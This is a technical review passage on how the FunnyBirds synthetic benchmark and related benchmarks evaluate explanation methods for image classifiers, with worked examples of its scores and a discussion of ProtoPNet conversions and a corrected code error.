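The pictures and the network need several checks before any explanation is evaluated. The first is whether the pictures contain enough information to identify the species. Hesse and colleagues gave the 500 test images to a human expert, who got 97.4% right. A much lower figure would have suggested that many birds were impossible to identify, perhaps because the viewpoint hid an important part. The expert made 13 errors, while the published ResNet-50 made one (99.8% accuracy), so most of the expert's errors were probably slips.

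Anyone who changes how the birds look has to repeat this check. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues turned the birds into black-and-white silhouettes for their own benchmark, which made some species that had differed only in colour look identical. The researchers had to drop three of the 50 classes as a result.

The next check is the network's accuracy, which would show if the network is easy to explain because it is too simple to do the task. Accuracy is also the usual evidence that a network has learned the intended reasoning, so Hesse and colleagues want it to be close to 1 when they compare explanations with the sufficient sets. They leave misclassified images out of that comparison.

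The researchers' results for seven networks include background independence, which measures how little a network depends on background objects. All seven started from weights trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained each network twice on the bird images and kept the more accurate version.

| Network | How it works | Accuracy | Background independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Passes the image through 50 layers of learned filters, with shortcuts between layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
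| VGG16 | Uses an older and simpler stack of filters | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ViT-B/16 | Cuts the image into small squares and learns how they relate | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| BagNet | Scores small patches separately and combines the results | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X-DNN | Leaves out the constant terms that networks normally add in each layer | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| B-cos network | Trains its weights to line up with the important parts of the input | 0.96 | 0.87 |
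| ProtoPNet | Compares patches of the image with examples from the training set | 0.94 | 1.00 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy of 0.94 means about 30 errors in 500 images. Leaving those images out only partly solves the problem, because a network that confuses some species may have learned an incomplete way of recognising others. It may classify these correctly only because the 50 classes include no similar bird.

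Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that a classifier's accuracy matters less when the correct explanation comes from removing parts of the image. One of their classifiers, which reads the outlines of the silhouettes as a sequence of numbers, had an F1 score of only 0.63 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1). They used it anyway because removing a part still shows how the output depends on it, whether the output is right or wrong. This argument is sound for scores that use measured importance, but it doesn't apply to sufficient sets, which describe what a successful network needs.

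Another check is to remove all five parts and see whether anyone can still classify the picture. Hesse and colleagues found that accuracy was no better than random guessing, or 2% for 50 classes. Higher accuracy would show that something other than the parts, such as the lighting or the background, revealed the species.

The strength of this evidence depends on how the classifier was trained. The label for a picture with no parts assigns equal probability to all 50 species, so a network trained on such labels learns to do the same even if the background contains a clue to the species. A stricter test would train a separate network to identify the original species from pictures without parts.

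### Background independence

Even when the background contains no information about the species, a network may react to it. Hesse and colleagues test this by removing the background objects one at a time and applying the same 5% limit as for parts. Background independence (BI) is the share of objects that pass:

BI = (objects whose removal lowers the target logit by less than 5%) / (all background objects in the test images)

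For example, if the logit for the correct species is 12, the limit is 5% of 12, or 0.6. If removing an object lowers the logit to 11.7, the object counts as unimportant. If the logit falls to 11.2, the network depends on the object.

A low background independence score would mean that the network responds to much of the picture. An attribution map that highlighted everything might then be correct, and it would automatically include the sufficient parts. Hesse and colleagues report the score so that readers can recognise such cases. The B-cos network scored 0.87, which means that its logit fell by at least 5% for 13% of the background objects when they were removed. An explanation that marks some of the background may therefore be accurate for this network, but it would almost always be wrong for ResNet-50.

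Under the 5% rule, an object whose removal raises the logit always passes, however large the change, so the measure misses objects that count against the correct species. The limit also depends on the size of the logits, which makes networks harder to compare. Adding 100 to every logit of a network wouldn't change its probabilities, but it would raise a target logit of 12 to 112 and the limit from 0.6 to 5.6. Unlike the other networks, the B-cos network was trained with a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so its logits may be on a different scale, which could explain some of its lower score.

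Removing one object at a time also misses cases where the network responds to any one of several similar objects, and it doesn't test lighting or viewpoint. The test without parts is therefore still needed even when background independence is high.

Newer benchmarks don't always include such a check. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) tests its method on pictures made from 16 abstract patterns. Six known rules assign the pictures to three classes, and four of the patterns play no part in any rule. As in FunnyBirds, the design determines which elements are relevant and which are irrelevant. However, the evaluation doesn't isolate possible background shortcuts, a limitation the paper acknowledges. If the background revealed the class, a network could classify the pictures without using any of the patterns, and the known rules would be the wrong standard for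 judging explanations of its predictions.

### Attributes that can only be varied

All of this relies on parts that can be left out of an image. Many properties, such as size and roundness, can't be left out because every shape has them to some degree. *FunnyNodules* (Gallée, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) extends the FunnyBirds approach to such properties. Its program draws abstract grey shapes that resemble lung nodules, the small spots on chest scans that radiologists assess for cancer.

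Six attributes describe each nodule. Five range from 1 to 5: roundness (from round to oval), spiculation (from no spikes around the edge to marked ones), edge sharpness (from sharp to soft), size and brightness. The sixth is internal structure, a small textured area that is either present or absent. A rule combines the attributes into a class from 1 to 5. To test a network, Gallée and colleagues change one attribute and keep everything else the same, including the picture's random details.

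It is hard to decide what to compare a nodule with when measuring the importance of its roundness. For a nodule without internal structure, the scoring rule adds 2 points if the roundness is 4 or 5 and subtracts 2 if it is 1 or 2. If such a nodule has a roundness of 5, changing it to 4 has no effect on the score, changing it to 3 lowers the score by 2, and changing it to 1 lowers the score by 4. Any of these differences could be used as the importance of roundness. A bird's beak has a more natural comparison, which is the same bird without a beak.

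Miró-Nicolau and colleagues had the same problem when they applied the approach to tables of numbers. They divided each number's range into 100 equal steps and measured how the output changed when they lowered a number by one step. This avoids choosing an arbitrary comparison value and keeps the changed input within the range used for training. But such a small step only measures how sensitive the output is near the current value, so it can miss effects that need a bigger change.

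Attributes are also harder to locate in a picture. Some FunnyNodules masks are specific, such as a ring around the border for edge sharpness, but for size and brightness Gallée and colleagues assume that the whole nodule is relevant. An attribution map that highlights the nodule therefore can't show whether the network used size or brightness.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applies both kinds of change to realistic images to test sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features. In one dataset, each pair of bird pictures differs in one attribute, such as a plain or spotted breast. In the other, an image generator removes every instance of one kind of object from a scene. Because a generator can leave traces or change something else, the researchers checked every removal with an automatic classifier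 and then by eye. FunnyBirds doesn't need this check because its program controls exactly what is in the scene.

### A rule that the networks only half learned

FunnyNodules also shows why it matters whether a network has learned the intended rule. The effect of roundness reverses when a nodule has internal structure:

| Roundness | Points without internal structure | Points with internal structure |
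|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 (round) | −2 | +2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 or 5 (oval) | +2 | −2 |

Gallée and colleagues set the other four attributes to 3, varied the roundness, and compared each network's predictions with the rule. The predictions of every network they tested followed the rule for nodules without internal structure but not for those with it.

Their overall accuracy figures don't show this. With 1,800 training images, four of the five networks predicted the class to within one point on at least 99.7% of the test images, and the fifth did so on 95.2%. Gallée and colleagues don't state how many training images the networks in the roundness test had seen, so the high figures may come from better-trained versions. The measure is also lenient, since a network that always answered 3 would be counted as correct for classes 2, 3 and 4. It would have been more informative to measure accuracy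 for each combination of roundness and internal structure, which is how Kim and colleagues checked their networks in SMERF.

An evaluator can't use the rule to judge explanations of a network that hasn't learned it. Suppose a network ignores internal structure and always raises the score for oval nodules. For an oval nodule with internal structure, a truthful explanation would give internal structure no importance and attribute the higher score to the oval shape. Both points contradict the rule, so the truthful explanation would get a low mark. An explanation that repeated the rule would get full marks despite misdescribing the network.

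The evaluator could train the network further until it follows the whole rule, or test explanations only on nodules where it already does. Alternatively, the evaluator could measure how the network responds when each attribute changes, and use those responses as the correct answer instead of the rule. This method also works for a badly trained network, but it tests only whether explanations describe what the network does.

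## Turning an explanation into a list of important parts

Removing a part from a bird gives one number, the change in the target logit. Explanations rarely come in that form. An attribution map of a FunnyBirds image has 65,536 numbers, one for each pixel, while other methods mark regions or draw boxes. Hesse and colleagues therefore convert every explanation into statements about parts before they score it. They call the conversion rules interface functions, and there are two of them:

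- PI (part importance) gives each of the five parts a number.
- P gives a list of the parts that count as important. A threshold, t, controls how easily a part gets onto the list.

The controlled synthetic data check (CSDC), preservation check (PC) and deletion check (DC) test whether the list includes enough parts, and distractibility (D) tests whether it leaves out irrelevant ones. Single deletion (SD) and target sensitivity (TS) use the numbers from PI instead of the list.

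### From pixels to parts

For an attribution map, PI is the sum of the attribution inside the part's mask. Hesse and colleagues first enlarge each mask with a 5-by-5 square, which adds two pixels on every side, so that the sum includes the part's edges. This enlarges the masks of small parts proportionally much more. A 6-by-6-pixel mask for an eye grows from 36 pixels to 100, while a 60-by-40-pixel mask for a wing grows by only 17%.

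A part enters the list P if its sum is more than a share t of the attribution in the whole image:

PI(part) > t × total attribution

Suppose the picture shows species A from the earlier example, which can be identified only by its hooked beak and red tail together. The map's attribution adds up to 100: 40 on the tail, 22 on the beak, 9 on the wings, 4 on the feet and 1.5 on the eyes. The remaining 23.5 is on the body and the background, which aren't among the five parts.

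| Threshold t | Parts in the list |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Tail, beak, wings, feet, eyes |
| 0.02 | Tail, beak, wings, feet |
| 0.05 | Tail, beak, wings |
| 0.10 | Tail, beak |
| 0.30 | Tail |

With the same map, a threshold of 0.10 gives exactly the sufficient set, 0.01 includes every part, and 0.30 leaves out the beak. Hesse and colleagues choose t to balance the completeness scores against distractibility, and their published code tries 80 values. For Input×Gradient, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, the best threshold on ResNet-50 was 0.0162, so a part needed less than 2% of the attribution to count as important. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) tests a new attribution method on the benchmark with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.50.

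PI is a sum, not an average, so it favours large parts. A map that spread attribution evenly over the bird would give the wings a higher PI than the eyes just because the wings cover more pixels.

Many maps also contain negative values, which mark pixels that count against the class. In a sample output in the code's documentation, the tail has a PI of 0.32 and the beak has −1.25. The beak has the largest absolute value but ranks last by PI. This order is right for comparison with the logit, since removing a part that counts against a class should raise that class's logit.

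Negative values cause more trouble because they reduce the total. If a map has 60 units of positive attribution and 50 of negative, the total is only 10, so a part with 6 units has a share of 60%. The same t is then much easier to reach than in a map with no negative values.

### Attention, binary maps and boxes

Hesse and colleagues also define separate conversions for attention maps, binary maps and prototype explanations. Vision transformers such as ViT-B/16 calculate how much each square of the image draws on the others, and a method called Rollout combines these attention weights across the network's layers into a map. Binary maps, which the benchmark uses for LIME, mark each pixel as important or unimportant. Prototype explanations mark places in the image that resemble stored examples, and the benchmark represents these places as boxes.

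| Kind of explanation | How to compute PI | When a part enters P |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | Add up the attribution inside the enlarged mask | Its sum is more than a share t of the total |
| Attention | Same as for an attribution map | Same as for an attribution map |
| Binary map | Not defined | The map marks at least a share t of its pixels |
| Prototype boxes | Give each box a value (similarity × weight for the class) and add up the values inside the part | The boxes cover at least a share t of its pixels |

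The threshold therefore means different things for attribution maps and boxes. In an attribution map, the parts divide a fixed total. If no values are negative and the masks don't overlap, at most one part can have more than half of the attribution, so a t of 0.5 allows at most one part onto the list. With boxes, each part's coverage is measured separately. One box around the whole bird puts all five parts on the list at any threshold, and at a t of 0.02, a box that covers 20 pixels of a 1,000-pixel wing is enough to add the wings.

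Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that people read explanations in different ways, so there may be no single correct way to turn one into a list of important parts. They advise caution when comparing different kinds of explanation.

### Single deletion

Single deletion tests whether PI puts the parts in the right order. For each image, the evaluator removes the five parts one at a time, records how far the target logit falls, and compares the order of these drops with the order of the PI values. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. With five parts and no ties,

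ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

Here is the calculation for the map of species A, with invented logit drops:

| Part | PI | Rank by PI | Drop in logit | Rank by drop | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tail | 40 | 1 | 5.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Beak | 22 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wings | 9 | 3 | 2.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Feet | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Eyes | 1.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 0.8. To get a score between 0 and 1, Hesse and colleagues average ρ over all N images and rescale it:

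SD = 1/2 + (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_N) / 2N

An image with a ρ of 0.8 contributes 0.9. A score of 0.5 means no relation on average, which is easy to forget when most other scores in a table start from 0. An SD of 0.6 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.2.

The score depends only on the order of the parts, so every swap of neighbouring ranks lowers it by the same amount. In the example, swapping the feet and the eyes, whose drops differ by 0.2, lowers the map's score as much as swapping the beak and the wings, whose drops differ by 0.7. This could matter a good deal in FunnyBirds, because training on incomplete birds probably leaves many parts with drops close to zero, and their order may be mostly noise.

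Hesse and colleagues found that all the methods they examined were weak on correctness, which SD measures. They suggest that the methods can't reliably convey relative importance, or that an attribution map is too simple to describe the network. Noise in the order of unimportant parts may also be a cause.

### Target sensitivity

An explanation should change when the class being explained changes. To test this, Hesse and colleagues take a picture of a bird and choose two other species that each share exactly two parts with it, with no overlap between the pairs. For example, the bird might share its beak and tail with species F, and its feet and wings with species G. The evaluator explains F's logit and G's logit separately for the same picture. The beak and tail should get a higher combined PI in the explanation for F than in the explanation for G, and the reverse should hold for the feet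 and wings.

| Parts | PI when explaining F | PI when explaining G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak and tail | 7 | 3 | Correct |
| Feet and wings | 4 | 2 | Incorrect |

This picture scores 0.5, because one of the two comparisons is correct. Over N pictures,

TS = (number of correct comparisons) / 2N

Hesse and colleagues use only pictures where removing F's parts lowers F's logit more than removing G's parts does, and the reverse holds for G. Without this condition, the test could penalise an explanation for accurately describing a network that ignored the shared parts.

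Random guessing gives a TS of 0.5. Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows the network's output as a blurred image becomes sharp, did little or no better in tests by Myana and colleagues. It scored 0.49 on ResNet-50, 0.58 on VGG16 and 0.53 on a vision transformer.

Negative values seem to help on this test. When Hesse and colleagues replaced the values of Integrated Gradients with their absolute values, TS fell from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50, from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG16 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on ViT-B/16. They explain that negative values help identify regions that don't belong to the class.

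### Zeros that aren't failures

The published results list an SD and a TS of 0 for LIME on all three networks, but neither score exists, because PI is not defined for a binary map such as LIME's. A real SD of 0 would mean that LIME put the parts in exactly the reverse order on every image. Rollout's TS of 0 is also a missing score. Rollout produces the same map whichever class the evaluator asks about, so Hesse and colleagues state that the test cannot be computed for it. Its SD, which doesn't require a second class, was a fairly high 0.76.

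The zeros still count towards the overall score, which is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity. So LIME's overall score was about 0.3, even though its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91. Leaving the cells blank would have been clearer.

Treating LIME as binary was also a choice, since LIME gives each region a weight. The weighted-formula benchmark used those weights, and a conversion that kept them would have made both scores available.

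A zero on TS can also come from ties. The test requires one value to be strictly greater than the other, so two identical explanations fail both comparisons. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) tested several networks that use prototypes, including PIP-Net, which had a TS of 0.00. They conclude that its prototypes often fail to highlight the features that separate the classes. But guessing would score 0.5, so highlighting the wrong parts is unlikely to fail every time. PIP-Net used only two prototypes per prediction on average, so its explanations for species other than the predicted one may often be empty, and two empty explanations would tie. Empty explanations would still be a limitation of PIP-Net, but a different one from highlighting the wrong parts.

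### Two ways to convert ProtoPNet

The choice of conversion has attracted the most attention for ProtoPNet. This network stores patches of training images, called prototypes, each of which belongs to a class. It compares each location in a new image with each prototype, which gives one similarity map per prototype. To get a class's logit, it multiplies the highest value in each map by a weight for that class and adds up the results. The explanation shows places in the new image beside the prototypes they resemble.

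ProtoPNet marks such a place by drawing the smallest box that contains the top 5% of the similarity values. Hesse and colleagues used these boxes to compute PI and P. Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024) object in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* that a box only roughly summarizes the similarity map. If the highest values are at the beak and the tail, the box must also include whatever lies between them. In one of their examples, a prototype's box covered almost the whole bird, and the eyes got a PI of 333.04 when they should have got 0.

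They propose using the similarity maps directly:

1. Take the similarity map of each prototype that belongs to the class.
2. Multiply the map by the prototype's weight for that class.
3. Add the weighted maps together to get a single attribution map.
4. Add up the values inside each part's mask to get PI, and put a part in P if its sum is more than a share t of the map's total.

In their illustration, the beak gets 488, the legs 371 and the eyes 74. With their threshold, the list includes the beak, legs and wings but not the eyes.

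This proposal replaces the boxes with finer maps and changes the rule for P to use a part's share of the total instead of the area covered. The new rule would probably shorten the lists even if the maps were no more precise, because a larger share for one part leaves less for the others.

### An error in the code

Opłatek and colleagues submitted their paper before the full FunnyBirds code was public, so they rewrote the ProtoPNet experiment from its published description and trained their own networks. When the original code and network came out, they found a serious error in the code and reported it to its developers. They later added an erratum that replaces their earlier comparison with results from the corrected code.

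| Score | Boxes, with the error | Boxes, corrected | Similarity maps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDC | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| PC | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| DC | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| SD | 0.24 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TS | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

Correcting the error raised SD from 0.24 to 0.75 and TS from 0.46 to 0.56. The scores that use the list of parts hardly changed, which suggests that the fault was in the calculation of PI.

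ProtoPNet's original SD of 0.24 should have prompted an investigation. It corresponds to an average correlation of 2 × 0.24 − 1 = −0.52, so the explanations appeared to rank the important parts low and the unimportant ones high. With 500 test images, an explanation that ordered the parts at random would have an SD between 0.48 and 0.52 about 95% of the time, so a score as low as 0.24 must have a systematic cause. The cause might be a programming error, but it might also be, for instance, that a map favours large parts while the network relies on small ones.

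Hesse and colleagues had a plausible explanation for the low scores. Earlier research had found that the similarities ProtoPNet detects often make little sense to people, and their own checks showed that it located parts badly. Of 1,000 patches it highlighted in test images, 26.3% touched no bird part and 18.5% contained four or five. These counts don't depend on PI, so they are still a reason to doubt that the patches help a reader. However, poor localisation alone would make the order of the parts more random, which would move SD towards 0.5, not far below it.

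The same check finds two milder cases in the results of Myana and colleagues. On ResNet-50, Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients both had an SD of 0.44, which corresponds to an average correlation of about −0.12. Both methods scored above 0.58 on the other two networks. Examining some individual images would help show whether this difference is a real property of the network.

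Papers have continued to use the wrong numbers. *SIC* (2025), which introduces another interpretable network, reports an SD of 0.72 for it against 0.24 for ProtoPNet. With the corrected SD of 0.75, ProtoPNet scores slightly higher than the new network, though its TS is still far lower. Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, compare their network's overall score of 0.73 with ProtoPNet's original 0.48. Two of them, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, had also worked on the re-examination. The corrected scores give ProtoPNet an overall score of about 0.69 with boxes and 0.74 with similarity maps, so ProtoQuant's lead shrinks to 0.04 or disappears.

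### Which conversion is right

With the error corrected, replacing boxes with similarity maps raised D, SD and TS and lowered CSDC, PC and DC. Opłatek and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the fact that boxes put too many parts on the list, which makes an explanation seem more complete than it is. The direction of the changes fits this account, but D rose by only 0.03. With similarity maps, the list still included 39% of the irrelevant components on average, compared with 42% with boxes. The erratum gives a single figure for each score and doesn't show how much the scores vary when training is repeated, so the change in D may be too small to be meaningful.

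The rise in SD from 0.75 to 0.83 is better evidence for similarity maps, because SD compares the explanation with the measured effect of removing each part. Similarity maps are also closer to the network's calculation, which uses similarity values, not boxes. But ProtoPNet shows boxes to its users, so an evaluator who wants to know whether those users get a good explanation should score the boxes.

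Similarity maps may not be accurate either. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) argue that the heatmaps from ProtoPNet and its successors are misleading, because the prototypes respond to the entire image and not to the object parts that the heatmaps highlight. A location in a late layer can depend on a large area of the image, so a high similarity value there doesn't show that the pixels at the corresponding position produced it.

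Adding up whole similarity maps introduces another discrepancy, because ProtoPNet's logit depends only on the highest value in each map. Suppose two prototypes both have a highest similarity of 1 and a weight of 3, so each adds 3 to the logit. One matches the image at a single location, and the other matches equally well at ten. The first prototype then adds 3 units to the summed map and the second adds 30, although they contributed equally to the prediction.

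Turbé and colleagues use a conversion that avoids this for their own network, ProtoFM. They divide each prototype's contribution to the logit among the image's locations, in proportion to how strongly each location matches the prototype:

PI at location i = sum over prototypes n of (contribution of n) × (match of n at i) / (total match of n over all locations)

In the example, the prototype with ten matches would give 0.3 units to each location, for a total of 3. The values over the whole image add up to the logit, so a part's PI is its share of that logit.

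With this conversion, ProtoFM had an SD of 0.72 and a TS of 0.99. These scores aren't enough to judge whether its explanations are better than ProtoPNet's, which were scored using other conversions. Switching from boxes to similarity maps changed SD by 0.08 for the same ProtoPNet network. SD and TS therefore depend on both the explanation method and the conversion, so a fair comparison needs either the same conversion for both methods or results for each method under several conversions.

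Overall scores are also comparable only if they average the same measures. Hesse and colleagues average only completeness, correctness and contrastivity, and the best of the 24 combinations they tested, BagNet, scored 0.90. Turbé and colleagues report an overall score of 0.92 for ProtoFM and conclude that it beats all 24, but their figure matches an average of five numbers, including accuracy and background independence. Averaging only Hesse and colleagues' three measures gives ProtoFM 0.88, slightly below BagNet.

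## Scoring whether an explanation includes enough

Three of the FunnyBirds scores check whether a list of parts includes enough to account for the prediction. The controlled synthetic data check (CSDC) compares the list with the sufficient sets, while the preservation check (PC) and the deletion check (DC) test the list on the network.

### Deriving the sufficient sets

A sufficient set has to rule out every other species, so the way to find one is to write down how each rival differs. Here are four invented species, all with the same black eyes:

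| Species | Beak | Feet | Tail | Wings | Differs from J in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | Hooked | Yellow | Red | Plain | – |
| K | Hooked | Yellow | Blue | Plain | Tail |
| L | Straight | Yellow | Red | Striped | Beak, wings |
| M | Hooked | Green | Red | Striped | Feet, wings |

To identify J, a set needs at least one part from each entry in the last column. K differs only in the tail, so every set must contain the tail. The wings rule out both L and M, which gives {tail, wings}. Without the wings, the set needs the beak to rule out L and the feet to rule out M, which gives {tail, beak, feet}. This set is larger, but it still counts as a smallest set because J would no longer be the only match if any part were removed.

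Researchers who work on formal explanations of classifiers use the same construction. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) calls a minimal group of features that guarantees a prediction an abductive explanation, and a minimal group whose change can alter the prediction a contrastive explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) proves that the abductive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every contrastive explanation, and vice versa. For J, the contrastive explanations are the three entries in the table: {tail}, {beak, wings} and {feet, wings}.

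A sufficient set in FunnyBirds only has to hold among the species in the dataset, whereas a formal explanation has to hold for every possible value of the remaining features. Adding a fifth species to the table could therefore make J's sets larger.

The real dataset has pairs as close as J and K. Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues (2026) point out in *What You See Is What You Certify* that species 10 and 24 differ only in their wings. Every sufficient set for either species must therefore include the wings.

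### How many parts it takes

The published part counts allow a rough estimate of how large the sets are among the 50 real species. Hesse and colleagues do not report this estimate.

There are 2,591 possible birds besides any given one, and 4 × 3 × 4 − 1 = 47 of them have the same tail and wings. The chance that none of the other 49 species is among those 47 is about

(1 − 47/2,591)^49 ≈ 0.4

The tail and wings together identify a species about 40% of the time. Adding the beak leaves only 3 × 4 − 1 = 11 other birds that match, which raises the chance to about 80%. A single part is almost never enough. Even the tail, which has the most variants, identifies a species only 0.3% of the time.

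Most of the smallest sufficient sets should therefore have two or three parts. Many species should also have several such sets, since adding up each of the ten pairs' chances of being sufficient gives an average of 1.4 sufficient pairs per species.

### The controlled synthetic data check

For each image, the evaluator compares the list P with every sufficient set S of the species and keeps the best match:

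image score = the largest value, over all sets S, of (parts in both P and S) / (parts in S)

CSDC = (sum of the image scores) / N

N is the number of images that the network classified correctly. For a picture of J, some possible lists score as follows:

| List P | Share of {tail, wings} | Share of {tail, beak, feet} | Image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, beak | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Tail, wings | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
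| Beak, feet | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Wings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| All five parts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula uses the best match because a network may rely on either set. By contrast, some benchmarks for graph networks, which classify sets of linked points, plant a house-shaped pattern, a triangle on top of a square, and count only the whole house as the correct explanation. Himmelhuber (2021), in *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations*, found that the triangle or the square alone also led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases. An explanation that marked only the triangle would lose points for leaving out the square, even though the triangle was usually enough. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) notes that when several explanations are correct, comparing with only one of them can make a good explanation look bad.

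The sufficient sets also need to be minimal. If the evaluator accepted {tail, beak, feet, eyes} as a sufficient set for J, the list {beak, feet, eyes} would score 3/4 instead of 2/3 because it includes the eyes, which are the same in all four species.

Scores below 1 are hard to interpret because they count matching parts rather than measure how close the list comes to identifying the bird. The list {beak, feet} scores 2/3 and the list {wings} scores only 1/2, although both narrow the choice to the same two species, J and K, which can't be told apart without the tail.

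Ngo and colleagues show how much this difference can matter. Their system, OCVE, reads each part from its own cropped picture and names a species only if no other species fits the parts it has read. For images of species absent from its training, it named a species 52% of the time and was wrong in 0.5% of those cases. The researchers then let it answer whenever at least two parts matched its best guess, without checking whether other species also fit. It answered for 79% of the images and was wrong 15.4% of the time. Even when they kept only the answers with the most matching parts, enough to cover 52% of the images again, 3.7% of those answers were wrong.

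CSDC also has no fixed chance level. For J, parts picked at random would get these average scores:

| Parts in the list | Average score for J |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 1.00 |

A score of 0.77 could therefore come from a short list of well-chosen parts or from three random ones. Adding a part never lowers the score, so FunnyBirds also needs distractibility to penalize irrelevant parts.

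The sufficient sets depend only on the species, but the viewpoint can hide a part in a particular picture. Ngo and colleagues counted a part as visible if it covered at least 15 pixels. By that standard, the visible parts identified the species in 91% to 94% of pictures of complete birds. In the rest, an explanation may be unable to show a full sufficient set. This limit is probably less strict in practice. ResNet-50 misclassified only one of the 500 test images, so it must have used some parts that covered fewer than 15 pixels.

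### What an accurate network must use

Hesse and colleagues compare explanations with the class design because, they argue, a network with accuracy close to 1 must consider at least one sufficient set. They exclude misclassified images to make sure this holds. If a network mistakes a J for a K, it may have misread the tail or ignored it. J's sufficient sets describe what it takes to recognise J, which the network failed to do, so they are the wrong standard for judging an explanation of its answer.

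The argument itself is sound. Suppose a network's answer depends only on the beak and feet. J and K have the same beak and feet, so the network gives both the same answer and gets at least one wrong. More generally, if the parts a network uses don't include a sufficient set, another species shares all of those parts, and the network can't classify both correctly. This assumes that nothing else in the picture reveals the species, which is why Hesse and colleagues tested birds with all five parts removed.

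The accuracy required depends on the size of the test. With an average of 10 test images per species, a network that couldn't separate one pair of species would get about 10 of the 500 images wrong and still reach 98%. ResNet-50's single error rules out such a failure, but ViT-B/16's 98% accuracy doesn't.

Leaving out the misclassified images doesn't solve this problem. A network that guesses between J and K is right about half the time, and the images it guesses correctly are still scored. An accurate explanation of those guesses would omit the tail and lose points for it.

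A network can also recognise J by default. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a graph network that outputs one class unless it finds a pattern belonging to the other. An explanation method can't find the pattern planted for the default class because the network doesn't use it. Similarly, a bird network could output J unless it detects a blue tail, a straight beak or green feet. Its output depends on all three parts, as the argument requires, because replacing any of them with one of these would change it. But the network would still output J if the parts were removed. The shared labels for incomplete birds discourage this shortcut.

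The main weakness of CSDC is that the argument doesn't establish which set the network uses. Suppose a network recognises J by its tail, beak and feet and ignores wings altogether. It classifies all four species correctly, since K has a blue tail, L a straight beak and M green feet. An explanation that lists the tail and wings gets a CSDC of 1, the same as one that lists the three parts the network used, even though it includes the wings, which the network ignored, and leaves out the beak and feet, which the network needed.

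If a species has two sufficient sets with no part in common, an explanation can score 1 without naming any part the network used. For example, {tail, beak} and {wings, feet} might each be enough to identify the same species. If the network uses only the tail and beak, an explanation that lists only the wings and feet still scores 1.

Training on incomplete birds should make such one-sided networks less common. But a network could still rely mainly on the beak whenever the beak is there, and CSDC would not show this.

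High accuracy also shows only that a network can tell apart the species it was trained on. Ngo and colleagues trained a network to name the variant of each part from the whole picture, then looked up the species that had those parts. They left 10 of the 50 species out of training. On complete birds of the other 40, the network was 93% accurate, and it named at least 94% of each kind of part correctly. On the 10 new species, it named only 26% of the tails correctly. When its answers for these new species matched exactly one species, that match was wrong 93% of the time.

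The network had not been trained on species 24. In one picture of that species, it predicted the wings that had usually appeared with that beak in training, and so classified the bird as species 10. Guessing the wings from the beak had worked well for the species it was trained on. Even a correct statement about a bird's wings may therefore be based on a different part of the bird.

### Testing the list on the network

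PC and DC address the question that CSDC leaves open by measuring how the network responds to the listed parts. The evaluator removes the unlisted parts for PC and the listed parts for DC, and keeps the body and background in both cases.

PC = (images whose predicted class stays the same with only the listed parts) / N

DC = (images whose predicted class changes without the listed parts) / N

Both formulas compare against the network's own prediction for the complete bird, so neither needs the sufficient sets. PC tests whether the listed parts are enough for the prediction, and DC tests whether the network still makes it without them. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) uses a similar pair of tests and calls the two properties sufficiency and necessity. The review by Nauta and colleagues lists 16 papers that used a preservation check but only six that used a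 deletion check.

The network that ignores wings shows what these tests can catch. Suppose it picks at random when several species fit the parts it uses. For a picture of J, the results would be:

| List | CSDC | Chance of passing PC | Chance of passing DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail, beak, feet (the parts it uses) | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Tail, wings | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Tail, beak | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| All five parts | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

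The wrong list scores poorly on PC. When only the tail and wings are left, the network detects a red tail, which fits J, L and M, so it predicts J only a third of the time. The correct list always passes, but so does the list of all five parts, because PC can't detect unnecessary parts.

DC separates the lists less clearly because it depends partly on luck. When the evaluator removes everything the network uses, the network has to guess among four species and still picks J a quarter of the time, which makes the correct list fail. With 50 species, a network with no parts left to use would rarely guess the original class. But if the remaining parts fit only two species, it would still do so half the time.

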